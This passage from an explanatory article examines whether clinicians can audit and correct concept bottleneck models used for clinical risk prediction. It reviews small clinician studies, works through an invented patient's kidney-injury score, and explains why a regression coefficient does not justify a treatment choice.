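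The closest study with clinicians used photographs rather than clinical notes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs, each showing either a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrheic keratosis, with help from a concept bottleneck model that classified 70% of the photographs correctly. The clinicians could move a slider for any concept, such as "plaque" or "scale". Seven of them did, making 93 changes, about half of which looked like attempts to see how the model would respond rather than corrections.

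The seven clinicians who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%. Their changes mostly made the concept values more accurate but not the model's predictions, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently from the clinicians. With 12 people, the study could have missed a useful benefit. As Bogani and colleagues point out, it also had no group that worked unaided or saw only the prediction, so it can't show whether the concepts helped.

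Searches of PubMed and of preprints since 2025 found no published study of clinicians using or correcting concept answers that a model extracted from text. The claims that such answers help people spot errors and make better decisions therefore seem to be untested for models built on clinical notes.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which covers medical AI in general, found that clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI's recommendation was wrong and often couldn't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Explanations helped only sometimes.

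### An audit of one patient

Suppose a hospital uses the ten-question kidney model that Feng and colleagues published, and has the language model quote the text behind each yes. An anesthesiologist wants to check the result for this invented patient:

> 66-year-old woman for elective laparoscopic gallbladder removal. CKD stage 3. Sepsis in 2021, fully recovered. BMI 34. CPAP at night. Blood pressure controlled on amlodipine. Heart rate 78.

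The table lists the language model's answers (also invented) and what each adds to the log-odds before and after the check.

| Question about | Answer | Supporting text | Contribution | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | Yes | "CKD stage 3" | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Active systemic infection | Yes | "Sepsis" | 0.72 | 0 |
| Sleep apnea | Yes | "CPAP at night" | 0.51 | 0.51 |
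| Obesity | Yes | "BMI 34" | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Minimally invasive surgery | Yes | "laparoscopic" | −0.74 | −0.74 |
| Hypertension | No | None | 0 | 0.31 |
| The other four | No | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.93 | 1.52 |

The anesthesiologist starts with the yes answers, because each has a quotation to look up. The sepsis was years ago, so she changes that answer to no. She then has to read the whole note to check the no answers, and finds that the patient takes amlodipine for her blood pressure. Taking such a drug counts as a yes to the hypertension question, so she changes that answer to yes.

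The corrections lower the woman's predicted odds of kidney injury from exp(1.93), or 6.9, to exp(1.52), or 4.6, times those of a patient whose ten answers are all no. We can't calculate her actual predicted risk because the published tables leave out the intercept, but if the patient with all no answers had a 2% risk, hers would fall from 12.3% to 8.5%.

If the anesthesiologist had checked only the yes answers, the sum would have been 1.21 and the odds ratio 3.4, which is too low. A doctor who already thinks a score is too high may well check only those answers. The new score is also approximate, because the regression was trained on uncorrected answers.

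Most tests of corrections don't involve a person. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a cancer imaging study, replaced only the wrong concept values with the true ones, which raised the AUC by 0.011 to 0.139, depending on the type of lesion. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes somebody already knows which values are wrong.

Correcting only some values can make predictions worse. The model in *TRACE* (2026) assesses brain tumors from repeated scans, and some of its concepts depend on others, such as a percentage change calculated from a measurement. When researchers corrected more than two concepts in random order, the model performed worse than it did with no corrections, because the linked values no longer agreed.

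The quotations also need care, because people may accept a wrong answer when a source seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician was right at first and the model was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the model's answer in the cited sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, but those who thought a source supported it did so in only 8 of 23.

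The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already had doubts may have been more likely to see support. The numbers are also small, and the system was not a concept bottleneck model. Still, a quoted word could easily mislead in the same way. For example, "sepsis" can look like proof of a current infection if the reader misses a date showing that it was an earlier one.

### Why a coefficient is not a reason to treat

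Even when all ten answers are right, the anesthesiologist can't tell from the contributions what to change. Using a CPAP machine counts as a yes to the question about sleep apnea. If the woman stopped using hers and the next note no longer mentioned it, the answer could become no. Her predicted odds would then fall by 40%, even though her kidneys would be no safer.

The negative coefficient for minimally invasive surgery isn't enough reason for surgeons to choose the technique, because the coefficient can be negative even if the technique makes no difference. Suppose that 5% of fit patients and 20% of frail patients develop kidney injury whichever technique the surgeon uses, and that surgeons mostly choose minimally invasive surgery for fit patients. Kidney injury would then be less common after minimally invasive surgery only because those patients were fitter.

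| Operation | Fit patients | Frail patients | Kidney injuries | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyhole | 400 | 100 | 40 | 8% |
| Open | 100 | 400 | 85 | 17% |

A regression with this one question gives keyhole surgery a coefficient of −0.86, further from zero than the −0.74 in the published model. Patients who have keyhole surgery do get fewer kidney injuries, but this association doesn't show that switching a frail patient to keyhole surgery would lower her risk. The published model adjusts for some differences in health, such as heart failure, but it has no question about frailty. Keyhole surgery may still protect the kidneys, but finding out would take a randomized trial or a study designed to separate the effect of the technique from the choice of patients.

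The score can be useful even if it is unclear which of the ten findings is responsible. A hospital can use it to identify high-risk patients, then monitor them more closely or avoid giving them drugs that harm the kidneys. Separate studies would have to test whether those measures work.

After the clinicians in the readmission study learned which concepts came from BC-LLM, they said the hospital could try acting on some of them, for example by making sure that follow-up appointments were scheduled. The idea is worth testing, but the model is not evidence that it would work. Patients with a stable home and a working phone may be easier to schedule, and they might be less likely to be readmitted anyway. To test it, the hospital could give a randomly chosen half of its patients extra help with scheduling and compare how many in each half are readmitted.
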